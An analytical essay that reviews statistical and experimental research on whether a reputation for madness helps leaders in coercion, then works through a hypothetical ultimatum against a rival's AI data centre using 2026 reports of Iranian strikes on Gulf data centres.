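McManus's *Crazy like a Fox?* (2021) was the first large statistical test of the madman theory. She studied hundreds of disputes, most of them unremarkable, to find out how often a reputation for madness helps leaders. Her data cover 1986 to 2010, so they include Saddam Hussein and Qaddafi but not Hitler, Khrushchev or Trump. When Trump first took office, McManus, Gerard and colleagues, in *Trump's foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a Madman advantage*, had already reported early results that gave the theory little support.

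In the finished article, which went online in December 2019, McManus miscoded the share of military capabilities that each state in a pair held, a variable she used in all her main calculations. She published new results in a correction with the same title, *Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus 2020). Most of her conclusions stayed the same, but the results about the effect of military power changed considerably. The results below are the corrected ones.

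### Turning newspaper adjectives into scores

McManus could not ask foreign ministries which leaders they considered mad, so she used newspapers instead. The *Online Appendix to "Crazy like a Fox?"* describes how research assistants searched major English-language publications for "leader," "president" or "prime minister" within five words of "crazy," "insane" or "irrational." They ran the same search for "unpredictable," "erratic," "hawkish" and "resolute," which allowed McManus to compare madness with other reputations.

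The assistants then checked whether each result described the current leader of a country. They counted remarks about a leader's personality, policies or government, and they counted quotations, even when several newspapers printed the same one. In a typical example, Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir, called Saddam "this crazy man" in February 1991. The assistants ignored denials that a leader was irrational and anything leaders said about themselves.

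Raw counts would make every American president look mad, because newspapers write so much about them. McManus estimated how many articles a typical leader of each country would get in a year, from facts such as its population, income and region. Leading the United States added about 44,600 articles to the estimate, and leading Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand added about 10,800. She then divided the number of madness words by this estimate. She used the estimate instead of the leader's actual coverage, which would have been simpler, because some leaders get more coverage for seeming mad and she didn't want to cancel that out.

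Most leaders scored zero in most years. McManus rated each yearly score above zero as a "strong" reputation for madness if it was in the top 15 percent of such scores, and the rest as "slight". Yinlong Li, a political scientist who later reused the data, added up each leader's scores. Saddam Hussein had the highest total, followed by Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe, Abdalá Bucaram of Ecuador, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad of Iran, Kim Jong Il of North Korea and Qaddafi. George W. Bush, Tony Blair and the Australian prime minister John Howard had only slight reputations.

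Most of these names are unsurprising, but Bucaram's case shows a weakness of the method. He had the highest single-year score of any leader, although he was president for only about six months before Ecuador's Congress removed him for mental incapacity. His reputation for madness had little to do with threats against other countries. A slight reputation could also come from a few ordinary political insults. Democratic leaders were more likely than others to have a slight reputation, but not a strong one, perhaps because their domestic opponents can insult them freely.

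### Rivals picked more fights with leaders they thought mad

McManus measured success with a standard list of militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. To study deterrence, she took pairs of states that might fight, such as neighbours, and checked whether state A started a dispute with state B in a given year. This gave her 62,384 observations, and A started a dispute in 0.7 percent of them. If a reputation for madness deters attacks, rivals should start fewer disputes with leaders who have that reputation.

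States started more disputes against leaders with a strong reputation for madness. The estimate controlled for distance, military power, democracy, each leader's recent record of starting disputes, and how long the two states had been at peace. It used madness scores from the previous year, so that the dispute itself could not have caused the reputation. The coefficient for a target with a strong reputation was 0.902, with a standard error of 0.140, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

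In this kind of model, called a probit, a coefficient shifts an underlying score, which a bell curve then converts into a probability. A 0.7 percent risk corresponds to a score of about −2.46. Adding 0.902 raises the score to −1.56, which corresponds to a risk of about 6 percent. A leader with an average risk of facing a dispute from a particular state would therefore face more than eight times that risk if he had a strong madness reputation, although in most years that state would still not start a dispute with him.

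This is a rough calculation for one pair of states with average risk. McManus averaged her predictions over all pairs, which gives smaller differences. She found that leaders with slight reputations were about 1.4 times as likely to be targets as leaders with none, whereas the rough method gives 1.6.

Rivals did not start noticeably more or fewer disputes with leaders whom newspapers often called hawkish or resolute. This makes it less likely that McManus's result for leaders called mad reflects only the disputes that any tough leader attracts.

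### Crises and military power

A leader who fails to deter attacks might still win the disputes he starts. McManus tested this on 759 disputes. She counted a dispute as a failure for the leader who started it if the target responded with military action of its own, which researchers call reciprocation. Targets reciprocated in 41.8 percent of the disputes.

By the same rough arithmetic, an initiator's strong reputation for madness raises the chance of a military response from about 42 percent to 59 percent (coefficient 0.436, standard error 0.156). A slight reputation had no clear effect on average.

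The average combines different results for strong and weak countries. McManus expected a reputation for madness to do more harm to powerful leaders because of the commitment problem. A target has more to fear later from a mad leader with a large army, so it has less reason to trust his promise to stop. The corrected results for crises fit this expectation. The table below gives approximate chances of a military response, calculated from her coefficients on the assumption that a leader with no such reputation always faces a 42 percent chance.

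| Initiator's share of the pair's military capabilities | No madness reputation | Slight reputation | Strong reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 42% | 15% | 38% |
| 50 percent | 42% | 26% | 53% |
| 90 percent | 42% | 44% | 73% |

A slight reputation for madness seems to help a leader whose country has less than about 40 percent of the two countries' combined capabilities. Above that level, the benefit could be due to chance. The correction changed these results more than any others, so the original article is not a reliable source for them.

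The commitment problem explains the deterrence figures less well, because in deterrence a reputation for madness did more harm to leaders of *weaker* countries. McManus suggests that the commitment problem may be worse between states already in a conflict. A simpler explanation is that powerful countries attack weak ones because they can, which would fit Iraq and Libya. The statistics also cover only what states did, so they cannot show whether anyone doubted a leader's promises.

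It is unclear what these findings imply for a confrontation between the United States and China over AI. Neither country is weak compared with the other, so the result that most favours the madman theory probably would not apply. Almost no leader of a major power in the data had a strong reputation for madness, so there is little direct evidence about how a rival would respond to such a leader.

### How well the results hold up

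McManus repeated her calculations with many changes, and one of the two main results held up much better than the other. The table gives the coefficient for a strong madness reputation in some of these tests. An asterisk marks coefficients that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time if there were no real effect.

| Test | Deterrence (target's reputation) | Crises (initiator's reputation) |
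|---|---|---|
| Main result | 0.902* | 0.436* |
| "Strong" means the top 20 percent | 0.912* | 0.249 |
| Without quotations | 0.997* | 0.219 |
| Only publications from outside the United States | 0.920* | 0.430 |
| Reputation averaged over five years | 0.691* | 0.072 |
| Reputation averaged over ten years | 0.736* | −0.060 |
| Only disputes where the initiator wanted to change something | Not tested | −0.313 |

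The deterrence result held in all of these, and also when McManus compared only similar leaders, matching them on regime type, time in office, the number of disputes their country had been in, whether their country was Western and whether they were former rebels.

The crisis result is much weaker. Only about 14 of the 759 disputes had an initiator with a strong madness reputation, so reclassifying a few leaders can change the result. The effect grew under stricter definitions of a strong reputation, and it held when McManus dropped English-speaking Western countries. But it disappeared when she averaged reputations over five or ten years, which is a problem for a theory about reputation because reputations are supposed to last. Perhaps newspapers call a leader mad when a dispute is already getting worse, and the dispute causes both the insults and the military response. Averaging could also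 hide a real effect, because a leader who has only recently begun to seem mad would get a low ten-year score.

Kim et al. found a similar pattern inside autocracies. Leaders with a reputation for madness were more likely to purge members of the elite violently, but mostly in the short term. A recent burst of press comments may therefore predict a leader's next actions better than his long-term image does.

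The last line of the table seems the most relevant to a demand that a rival stop building something. It covers only the 491 disputes in which the initiator was trying to change the existing situation, which are the closest to compellence. In these disputes, a strong reputation for madness no longer appears harmful, but the estimate is too uncertain to show a benefit either. McManus's data therefore provide very little evidence on whether a leader with such a reputation can compel a rival to give something up.

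### Press bias and existing enemies

The newspapers may have been biased. Western journalists could be quicker to call a leader mad if he opposes the West, and Western governments are also more likely to confront him. Leaving out American publications or English-speaking Western countries did not remove the deterrence result, but every publication in the search was in English. In a crisis, the opinion that matters is the other government's, and a Chinese or Iranian official may judge whether a leader is mad from very different sources.

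Officials also have reasons to exaggerate. When Shamir called Saddam crazy, Iraq had been firing missiles at Israel for weeks. Leaving out quotations removed many remarks of this kind. The deterrence result then became slightly stronger, but the crisis result weakened, so the crisis result may depend partly on what politicians said about leaders they were already confronting.

Reverse causation is harder to rule out. Leaders who had recently started disputes or had been in office for a long time were more likely to get a reputation for madness. McManus allowed for recent disputes and used the previous year's reputation, but some feuds last for many years. When she looked only at pairs of states that had clashed in the previous 15 years, the coefficient for deterrence fell from 0.902 to 0.524. This suggests that part of the original result arose because leaders with a reputation for madness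 had more long-standing enemies, though the remaining effect is substantial.

Another problem is that the data count each member of a coalition separately. Twelve of the 20 observations with the most influence on the deterrence result involve Saddam. Another four pair Slobodan Milosevic, the Serbian leader, with the leaders of the United States, Britain, France and Greece in 1992, and are close to being one event counted four times. McManus adjusted her standard errors for repeated observations of the same pair of states, but this does not account for coalitions, because each member forms a different pair with the target. No single observation has enough influence to be a problem by the usual rule of thumb, but the result may still rest on fewer independent events than the 62,384 observations suggest.

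### Why a target that doesn't fight hasn't necessarily given in

The crisis measure counts an initiator as successful if the target does not respond with force. But a target that does not use force may have given in, complained to the United Nations or ignored the threat. One of the more influential cases is a 1986 dispute between Argentina and Taiwan, presumably the one in which the Argentine coast guard sank a Taiwanese fishing boat. If Taiwan sent no warships to the South Atlantic, that is little evidence that Argentina had coerced it.

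McManus's own results give another reason to doubt that leaders who don't respond to a dispute are giving in. Leaders with strong madness reputations were less likely to respond when someone else started a dispute with them, with the chance of a response falling from 42 percent to about 22 percent (coefficient −0.563). This result also weakens in several of the tests. If holding back meant giving in, leaders like Saddam would be unusually easy to coerce, and most governments have not found them so.

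Meilin Li's *Understanding the effect of madman leaders on economic sanctions* (2025) found roughly the opposite, that leaders with a reputation for madness were less likely to back down. Li examined every case of sanctions by the United States, the United Nations or the European Union from 1989 to 2012 and compared similar cases. Li argues that these leaders are protecting their reputation. Governments may instead demand more from leaders they consider mad, and any leader would be less willing to meet larger demands. Either way, a leader can avoid a fight with a stronger opponent and still refuse its demands.

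Targets seemed somewhat less likely to respond with force to leaders who had recently bluffed, although the result falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance. McManus counted a bluff when a leader threatened or displayed force, never used it and did not win. It seems more likely that targets had stopped taking these leaders' threats seriously than that bluffing had made later threats work better.

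The data could also miss some successes, because no dispute is recorded when a leader frightens his neighbours into doing what he wants before he threatens anyone. McManus tried a model that accounts for which pairs of states get into disputes. In that model, a strong reputation looked even more harmful in crises, with a coefficient of 0.850. This is some evidence that hidden successes don't explain her result, but such models depend heavily on their assumptions, and the number of mad initiators was tiny.

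### Peace pacts with leaders thought mad

Neighbours who fear a leader may seek a promise of peace from him. Yinlong Li looked for evidence of this in nonaggression pacts, treaties in which states promise not to use force against each other. Using McManus's scores for the same years, Li estimated that a given pair of states had a 0.23 percent chance of signing one in a given year if neither leader had a reputation for madness. The chance rose to 0.29 percent with a slight reputation and to 1.02 percent with a strong one. The effect was smaller when the states were far apart or when the weaker one had more allies.

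Li thinks both sides have reasons to sign a pact. The neighbour gets some assurance without having to fight the leader or join him, and the leader becomes less isolated. The pact could also make his madness look limited to certain issues, the kind of madness McManus expects to help in bargaining. In 1989 Saudi Arabia and Iraq promised not to use force against each other. The next year Saddam invaded Kuwait, and Saudi Arabia joined the coalition against him.

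Some of this pattern may not be about reassurance, because leaders with strong reputations for madness were also more likely to sign defence and consultation treaties. But governments seem willing to negotiate with a leader they think is mad, so they may think his promises have some value. They may also sign because even a doubtful promise gives them time to find allies. Poland, for example, signed a pact with Hitler in 1934 and then turned to Britain for protection in 1939.

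## Survey and laboratory experiments on perceived madness

Leaders whom newspapers call mad differ from other leaders in many ways, such as tending to have more enemies, and statistics can only partly adjust for these differences. Experimenters avoid the problem by inventing the leader. In a typical survey experiment, everyone reads a vignette, which is a short description of an international crisis, and a computer randomly chooses whether the leader in it seems sane or mad. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so if they answer differently, the description of the leader is probably the reason.

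In a hypothetical experiment, 500 people read about a sane leader, and 40 percent would advise their government to give in to him. Another 500 read about a mad leader, and 48 percent would advise giving in. The estimated effect of madness is 8 percentage points, plus or minus about 6. That would be decent evidence that seeming mad helps, but it would also mean that the leader's madness made no difference to most people's advice.

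### Schwartz's five experiments

*Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz 2023) provides the most direct experimental test of the madman theory, using five survey experiments. Schwartz expected that scholars had underestimated the strategy's benefits abroad and neglected its drawbacks at home, and his results supported both ideas. Perceived madness gave a leader "limited advantages" in bargaining with foreign adversaries, but it also had "significant domestic costs" that could undo some of the benefit. Schwartz considers this clearer support for the theory than most earlier research had found, though most of that research had concluded that the strategy doesn't work.

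The words "limited" and "significant" do not establish that the domestic costs are larger than the bargaining gains. Researchers often call a result significant when chance is unlikely to explain it, however small it is. The two results also concern different things, bargaining with foreigners and standing with the public. Comparing them would require knowing how much a leader's threats weaken when he loses support at home. Schwartz says only that the domestic costs "potentially erode" the strategy's usefulness.

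A limited advantage could still help if the target is already close to giving in. The same experimental effect could matter a lot in a dispute over fishing rights but little in one over a project that a government thinks its future depends on.

### What a leader loses at home

Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* (May 2025) is evidently by Schwartz, since its writer draws on his own peer-reviewed surveys of the American public. It explains that voters at home tend to disapprove of a leader who seems crazy because they want competent leaders. Alexander Hamilton made much the same complaint about John Adams, a president from his own party, who he thought had "great and intrinsic defects in his character."

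In 1973 Nixon remarked in the Oval Office that "we are never going to have a madman as president," because the American system throws such people out every four years or so. According to Responsible Statecraft, this is a key reason he hid his own madman strategy from the public. Secrecy spared him public disapproval, but it also meant the Soviets had to work out for themselves what his bombers were doing.

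Disapproval at home weakens a threat because foreign governments can see it too, and they may doubt that an unpopular leader has enough support to begin a costly policy or keep it going. Suppose a target thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a sane leader would begin the campaign he threatens, and a 40 percent chance that a mad one would. If either leader would have enough support to finish it 90 percent of the time, the chances of a full campaign are 9 and 36 percent. But if voters dislike the mad leader so much that he would have to stop 55 percent of the time, his figure falls to 18 percent. That is still twice the sane leader's figure, but in the earlier example, a target that fully trusted the leader's promise of restraint gave in only when the risk passed 20 percent, so such a target would no longer give in to the mad leader.

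I made these numbers up, and they assume that an abandoned campaign does the target no harm.

The argument also applies best to policies that take months to work, such as tariffs or a blockade. A president can order an air strike in an evening, before voters form an opinion of it, though a rival might still expect public anger to discourage him from ordering another.

The tariffs of 2025 are the article's main illustration. After consumers and businesses reacted badly, Trump paused most of them for 90 days, before any country had made a deal. In May he cut the tariffs on China from 145 to 30 percent without getting any specific, substantive concession. Chinese leaders could reasonably have concluded that pressure at home would make him retreat. But this is weak evidence of what voters think of madness. The Yale Budget Lab estimated that the tariffs could cost the average household almost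 5,000 dollars that year, and a calm president would also have had trouble defending that.

Political scientists use the term *audience costs* for the support a leader loses at home by making a threat and then backing down. If those costs are high, he has a reason to follow through, which can make the threat more believable. In *An Experiment on Political Polarization and Audience Costs*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf tested whether Trump would still face such costs, in an experiment run between his election in 2016 and his inauguration. Republicans and Democrats punished him equally for backing down from a threat.

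A leader who seems mad may therefore lose support by making an extreme threat and lose more by dropping it. His rival has to guess which loss the leader fears more. The experiment is also old, and Trump's supporters have since watched him abandon many threats.

Advisers, like voters, can make it harder for a leader to carry out a threat. When Trump wanted to end the trade agreement with South Korea in his first term, his economic adviser Gary Cohn reportedly stole the letter of withdrawal from his desk before he could sign it. A foreign government that heard this story might conclude that Trump was willing to do something drastic but that his staff would stop him. Responsible Statecraft notes that he chose more loyal advisers for his second term, which makes it less safe to assume they would stop him.

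### Belief in the threat and belief in peace

Experiments that measure only whether people believe a threat probably overstate how well the madman strategy works, because a target also has to believe that giving in will bring peace. In a talk at the China Europe International Business School, McManus described research on both beliefs, including a survey and several survey experiments. She concluded that perceived madness makes a leader's threats more credible but his promises of peace less believable, particularly when his reputation for madness is very strong. She does not seem to have published these experiments in a journal, so it is probably best to treat the conclusion as provisional.

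Measuring only the first belief could be misleading. In the earlier example, the leader who seemed mad about everything made the most believable threat, but the target refused him, as it did the sane leader.

Vladimir Putin's threats over Ukraine show why it helps to ask separately whether people believe a leader would carry out a threat and whether they believe he would hold back if they conceded. After Putin invaded in 2022, Boris Johnson suggested that he might be "an irrational actor," and Marco Rubio, then a senator, thought he might have neurological problems. Putin's nuclear threats limited Western military aid for a while, but the United States and its allies later sent tanks, fighter jets and long-range missiles. McManus's 2025 article on Trump offers two possible reasons for this. Western analysts may have doubted that Putin would attack a nuclear-armed alliance, or they may have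 expected him to attack other countries if he won in Ukraine, whatever the West conceded. Outside observers can't tell which reason applied, because both lead to the same defiance. A survey could ask people which reason moved them, though its respondents wouldn't be the people who had to make the decision.

### Does madness make people want to give in?

*Fanatics, Fools, and Madmen* (2020), Nicholas Campbell-Seremetis's doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, is much more pessimistic about the strategy than Schwartz is. It argues that leaders who seem irrational are more likely to face threats and force, and more likely to do badly in negotiations, which is the opposite of what Schelling's argument suggests.

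His experiments measure what members of the public would want their government to do about a foreign leader. One uses a hypothetical scenario, and another uses the nuclear crisis between the United States and North Korea. Someone who reads about a mad dictator with missiles may fully believe his threats and decide that the safest response is to attack him first. That person would count as a success for the madman strategy in an experiment about credibility, but might count as a failure in one about policy. Schwartz and Campbell-Seremetis could therefore disagree about the strategy without disagreeing much about how people think.

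Campbell-Seremetis also objects to dividing leaders into mad and sane. He places beliefs about a leader's judgment on a spectrum that includes bias and incompetence as well as irrationality. He criticizes Schelling for moving between quite different ideas of irrationality. A leader is emotional in one of Schelling's anecdotes, erratic in another, and no more able to understand a warning than a puppy in a third. Experiments that tell participants a leader is "irrational" have the same problem, because each participant may imagine a different kind of leader.

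He ran two more surveys to find out what makes a leader seem irrational. One was a conjoint experiment, in which people saw pairs of leader profiles and chose between them. Researchers can vary several traits at random across many such pairs to estimate how much each trait affects the choice. Those estimates would be useful to a leader who hopes to fake madness and to a government trying to work out whether another leader is faking it.

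The dissertation also applies the argument to the Korean War. It argues that Washington dealt with communist China and the Soviet Union so differently because Americans thought China irrational and the Soviet Union reasonable. This is a good comparison because both were communist powers on the same side of the war. But Washington had other reasons to treat them differently, since Chinese troops were killing Americans in large numbers while the Soviet Union was keeping its own part small and secret.

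### Anger and inconsistency in the laboratory

Psychologists have studied a milder form of the same tactic in negotiation experiments. Participants bargain for something, so researchers can observe the concessions they make as well as those they say they would make.

In *Expressing Anger in Conflict*, Van Kleef and Côté (2007) varied how powerful participants were and whether their opponent's anger seemed appropriate. Participants with little power tended to concede to an angry opponent either way. More powerful participants did not, and they became more demanding when the anger seemed inappropriate. This is discouraging for a leader who wants to frighten a strong rival, because many versions of the madman strategy call for rage that seems out of proportion.

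*The Advantages of Being Unpredictable* (Sinaceur, Adam and colleagues, 2013) reports three experiments on negotiators whose emotions kept changing. In the first, pairs of people negotiated face to face, and one member of each pair showed either steady anger or a mixture of anger and happiness. In the second, participants received angry messages, happy messages or both from a simulated opponent. The third used a written scenario in which a negotiator switched between anger and disappointment. In all three, people conceded more to the inconsistent negotiator than to one who showed a single emotion, apparently because they felt less in control of the outcome.

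These results are the nearest thing to laboratory evidence for Ellsberg's unpredictable blackmailer, but the experiments differ greatly from a nuclear crisis. A participant who concedes too much loses a little in a game that ends the same day. He doesn't have to worry that his opponent will come back next month with another demand, and he can't put bombers on alert when he feels out of control. Some evidence from 1983 suggests that a frightened government might do that.

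### Can the public stand in for leaders?

Most survey experiments sample ordinary citizens because presidents and their advisers are few and have little time. Whether this matters depends on the research question. The public is the right group for studying the domestic political harm a madman strategy does to a leader, since it is voters' disapproval that the leader has to fear. Schwartz's evidence that Americans dislike leaders who seem mad is therefore easier to apply to the real world than any experiment in which citizens imagine how a foreign government would respond to a threat.

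Citizens may still judge foreign threats better than one would expect. According to *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* (2026), recent experiments have found that they judge a foreign state's resolve by its military capabilities, its stakes, its past behaviour and whether it sends costly signals. Strategists would use similar criteria. The leader's sanity is not among them, and a vignette that omits these facts may lead respondents to give his temperament more weight than they would if they knew them.

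Foreign policy professionals sometimes answer survey experiments differently from the public. *Replication data for public and expert preferences in survey experiments* (2025) describes two identical experiments about using force against other democracies, one with American citizens and one with State Department employees. The employees were more opposed to using force and had stronger preferences about war and peace in general. If the same were true of madness, an experiment on the public might underestimate how strongly officials would react. But neither that experiment nor the employees' answers about democracies would show which way officials would react.

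Researchers can put such questions to politicians. Renshon, Yarhi-Milo and Kertzer, in *Democratic Reputations in Crises and War*, ran survey experiments on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, to study the reputations of democracies. A similar experiment on perceived madness would be very valuable, although politicians answering a questionnaire don't have intelligence reports, worried colleagues or time to change their minds. Western officials had all of these when they dealt with Khrushchev, and over several months most came to think he was calmer than he looked.

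### Can a vignette convey a reputation?

Nixon's White House once described him to Soviet officials much as a survey vignette might describe a madman. McManus recounts that Leonard Garment, a White House adviser visiting Moscow, followed Kissinger's instructions and told the officials that Nixon was "more than a little paranoid" and "predictably unpredictable."

But Soviet officials had more reason than a survey respondent to doubt that a leader was mad. They knew that Garment worked for Nixon, and could ask why a loyal adviser would travel to Moscow to call his president paranoid. They also had years of evidence about Nixon's behaviour. Someone reading a vignette usually has no other information about the leader and no reason to suspect the narrator of lying, and so is willing to believe that the leader is mad. Nixon could not get Soviet officials to believe this about him even with a nuclear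 alert.

Renshon, Dafoe and Huth ran two survey experiments on reputation, one with an abstract scenario and one with a detailed conflict between the United States and Iran. They found that countries had large reputations of their own, and they argue that a reputation attaches mostly to whoever has the most influence over the decision. This suggests that a leader's madness should frighten people more when they think he decides alone. If a vignette does not name the leader, respondents have to guess how much power he has, and two who agree that he is crazy may disagree about whether his generals would obey him.

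Naming a real country solves some of this but creates another problem, because people already have opinions about North Korea or Iran. Campbell-Seremetis cites psychological research showing that racial stereotypes and even facial features affect judgments of a person's competence. Respondents' ratings of a leader's madness in a realistic vignette may therefore partly reflect their own preconceptions.

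### Why experiments favour the theory more than disputes do

McManus found that rivals started more disputes with leaders who had strong reputations for madness, while Schwartz found experimentally that seeming mad gives a leader some advantage. The results probably differ partly because McManus's dispute data cannot fully separate the effect of madness from that of a leader's existing feuds, whereas an experimenter can give sane and mad leaders the same enemies and army.

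However, experimenters also remove parts of the strategy itself. A real leader has to behave strangely for years to get a reputation for madness, and this makes enemies who can arm, find allies or attack early. An experiment that gives him the reputation without the history, and lets his target only yield or resist, leaves out much of what went wrong for Saddam and Qaddafi.

The leaders also differ. Many foreigners considered those with the highest madness scores in the press dangerous on almost every subject. An experimenter can describe someone merely hot-tempered, or obsessed with one issue, the sort of madness McManus expects to help. Her dispute data and Schwartz's experiments may not conflict much here, because a slight reputation for madness did seem to help the leaders of weaker countries in crises.

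Losing support at home probably doesn't explain the poor results in the dispute data. Saddam, Qaddafi and Kim Jong Il had little to fear from voters, and their reputations for madness don't seem to have helped them much. A democratic leader who tried the strategy would face the same problems with foreign governments and would also have to win elections.

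## An erratic leader threatens an AI data centre, worked through

Nobody seems to have published a recommendation that a government use a madman strategy to stop a rival's AI project. The people who come closest expect sane leaders to make the threats. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the originators of MAIM, says that it could be rational for the United States to threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would probably do something similar if the Americans got close to superintelligence. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument to examine it. His version includes physical attacks on computing and energy facilities, but the motive is again fear for a country's survival. Applying the madman theory to AI is therefore an inference from other kinds of crisis.

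Suppose two countries have nuclear weapons and large AI industries. One has a leader known for rages and sudden reversals. He announces that the other country must suspend a training run at a data centre he names. A training run is the weeks or months of computing that produce a new AI model. He says he will destroy the data centre with missiles if the run is still going in 30 days.

### A strike that only causes delay

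In the earlier example, the target lost 20 by complying and 100 if it was struck. It gave in if *p*, the probability of a strike after it refused, exceeded *q*, the probability of a strike after it complied, by more than 0.2. For a leader who seemed mad about one issue, *p* was 0.40 and *q* was 0.05, a gap of 0.35, so the target gave in.

But 100 may be far too high for one data centre. Engineers save copies of a model as they train it, and if a copy survives somewhere else, they can carry on once they find enough chips. Suppose the rival would lose only 30 from the strike, mostly in time and equipment. The gap between *p* and *q* must then exceed 20/30, or about 0.67. With *q* still at 0.05, the leader has to convince the rival that he is about 72 percent likely to attack a nuclear power over a computing project. Even the most frightening leader in the earlier table would fail, because his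 *p* is only 0.60.

A reputation for madness can raise *p*, but it doesn't make the missiles more destructive or the training run less valuable. It might make the rival fear attacks on more than one building, which would raise the loss it expects. But a rival that fears this will probably also worry about what the leader would do after it complied.

### Digging in

The rival can also refuse and *harden* the site, meaning protect it against attack. Suppose the strike would again cause a loss of 100, and that hardening costs 3 and halves that loss. The table gives the rival's expected losses.

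| How the leader seems | *p* | *q* | Refuse | Harden and keep training | Comply | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sane | 0.05 | 0 | 5 | 5.5 | 20 | Refuse |
| Mad about this issue | 0.40 | 0.05 | 40 | 23 | 25 | Harden |
| More frightening | 0.60 | 0.05 | 60 | 33 | 25 | Comply |
| More frightening, less trusted | 0.60 | 0.15 | 60 | 33 | 35 | Harden |

The leader who is mad about one issue succeeded in the earlier example, but he now fails by a small margin. He can get his way by seeming more dangerous, but only if the rival still trusts his promise of restraint. Complying is cheaper than hardening when:

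*p/2 − q > (20 − 3)/100 = 0.17*

Because hardening halves the damage, if the rival comes to think an attack after it complies is one percentage point more likely, the leader must convince it that an attack after it refuses is two points more likely to make up for it. If the rival sees a one-in-three chance that he would attack after it complied, even the certainty of a strike if it refuses is not enough to make it comply.

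The rival could also suspend the run and still harden the site. In the last row it would then lose 30.5, less than under any option in the table. The leader would get his pause, but he would face a better-protected rival if the run started again. He might also take the construction work as a sign that the run was about to restart.

These results depend heavily on the invented cost of 3 for hardening. In the second and fourth rows, the rival would comply if hardening cost more than 5. The results also assume that hardening doesn't change *p*. A sane leader has less reason to bomb a hardened data centre, so hardening might deter him. A leader who seems not to care whether the attack works would keep *p* high, which is one real advantage his reputation might give him.

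### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

The war with Iran offers some evidence of how attacks affect data centres and how their owners respond. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services sites, two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company. Amazon groups its data centres into zones so that if one zone fails, others can take over. The drones knocked out two of its three zones in the UAE, and banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service had outages.

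AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the disruption as local and limited, because Amazon could tell its customers to move their work to other regions. But the damaged sites were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), and *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customers had lost data permanently. A few drones can therefore close a data centre for more than six months while its owner keeps operating elsewhere. The lower figure of 30 is meant to represent roughly this situation, although moving a bank's records is easier than finding another site for a giant training run.

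Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked the Bahrain site because it did work for the American military. Amazon declined to comment. Tom's Hardware cites an Air Force contractor who said that classified work at the levels in question stays in US-only facilities, though some contractors' data might have been affected. TechRadar's claim that Iranian attacks knocked American war-fighting capabilities offline therefore looks doubtful, at least for these strikes.

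A later Iranian claim is also hard to confirm. In July the Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). A detailed Reuters report in September, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, mentions only the damage from March.

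Iran has also threatened data centres that it hasn't attacked. On 3 April the Guards released a video about Stargate UAE, a huge AI complex under construction near Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) quotes a spokesman threatening "complete and utter annihilation" of such facilities if Washington struck Iranian power plants. The video showed a map of the site, whose location was not public, and two people familiar with the matter told Reuters the map was correct. The accurate map made the threat more believable without anyone having to seem mad.

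In late November Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened American-linked data centres across the region if the United States resumed its strikes. He said this would start the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, 2026). Experts who spoke to CNN doubted his prediction and thought much of the cost could fall on the Gulf states (IBTimes UK, *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres*, 2026).

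Both were deterrent threats, and neither came with a demand to stop developing AI. Trump did not bomb the power plants in April, but a ceasefire was already being arranged, so it is hard to know whether the video made any difference. The March attacks happened during a war, and neither the UAE nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons. The attacks show that data centres are easy to damage, but they are weak evidence of whether a government would dare to hit one in the United States or China.

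The best evidence for the worked case is what the UAE did next. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that Emirati officials had started to reconsider a 5-gigawatt AI campus soon after the attacks began. In place of one site of 26 square kilometres, the country will probably build a network of data centres, perhaps with some underground and the most sensitive inside mountains. The plans include air defences, and probably blast-resistant concrete and spare power and cooling systems. Work on the first phase, which is Stargate UAE, is expected to continue with some extra protection. (G42, the Emirati company in charge, said the project was progressing as planned.)

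When someone threatened to destroy its AI facilities, the UAE hardened them and kept building. But it wasn't facing a demand to stop, so this doesn't show that it would have refused one.

Reuters could not find out what the changes would cost. Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* explains why dispersal may be expensive for AI in particular. The chips that train a large model constantly exchange results, and they do it fastest over very short cables. Spreading them across a country makes training slower and more expensive. A price of 3 may therefore be much too low for a country that wants to train the most advanced models.

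Hardening also takes time. The UAE was still revising its plans six months after the attacks. A rival with a 30-day deadline could put air defences around the building and copy the model to another site, but it could not move the data centre into a mountain. A sudden ultimatum gives the rival less chance to protect itself than months of wild threats would, but a leader needs months or years of strange behaviour to get a reputation for madness.

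### Seeing the red line and checking the halt

Naming a site avoids some of the vagueness that critics see in MAIM's red lines, because the rival knows which building the leader means. Mike Chapple, an IT professor quoted by AP, says data centres are massive and hard to hide. What happens inside them is much less visible. From a distance, a data centre that switched from training a dangerous model to answering customers' questions could look about as busy as before.

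AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a government could closely track a rival's computing power, chips and data centres and still misjudge its progress. Better algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from data may matter as much as hardware. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, which cost much less than leading American models, senior officials from two American administrations said it had surprised them. A government could also make the opposite mistake and treat a stockpile of chips for an ordinary cloud service as preparation for superintelligence. The article adds that progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to report, and that the AI tools advocates of deterrence hope will verify compliance do not exist yet.

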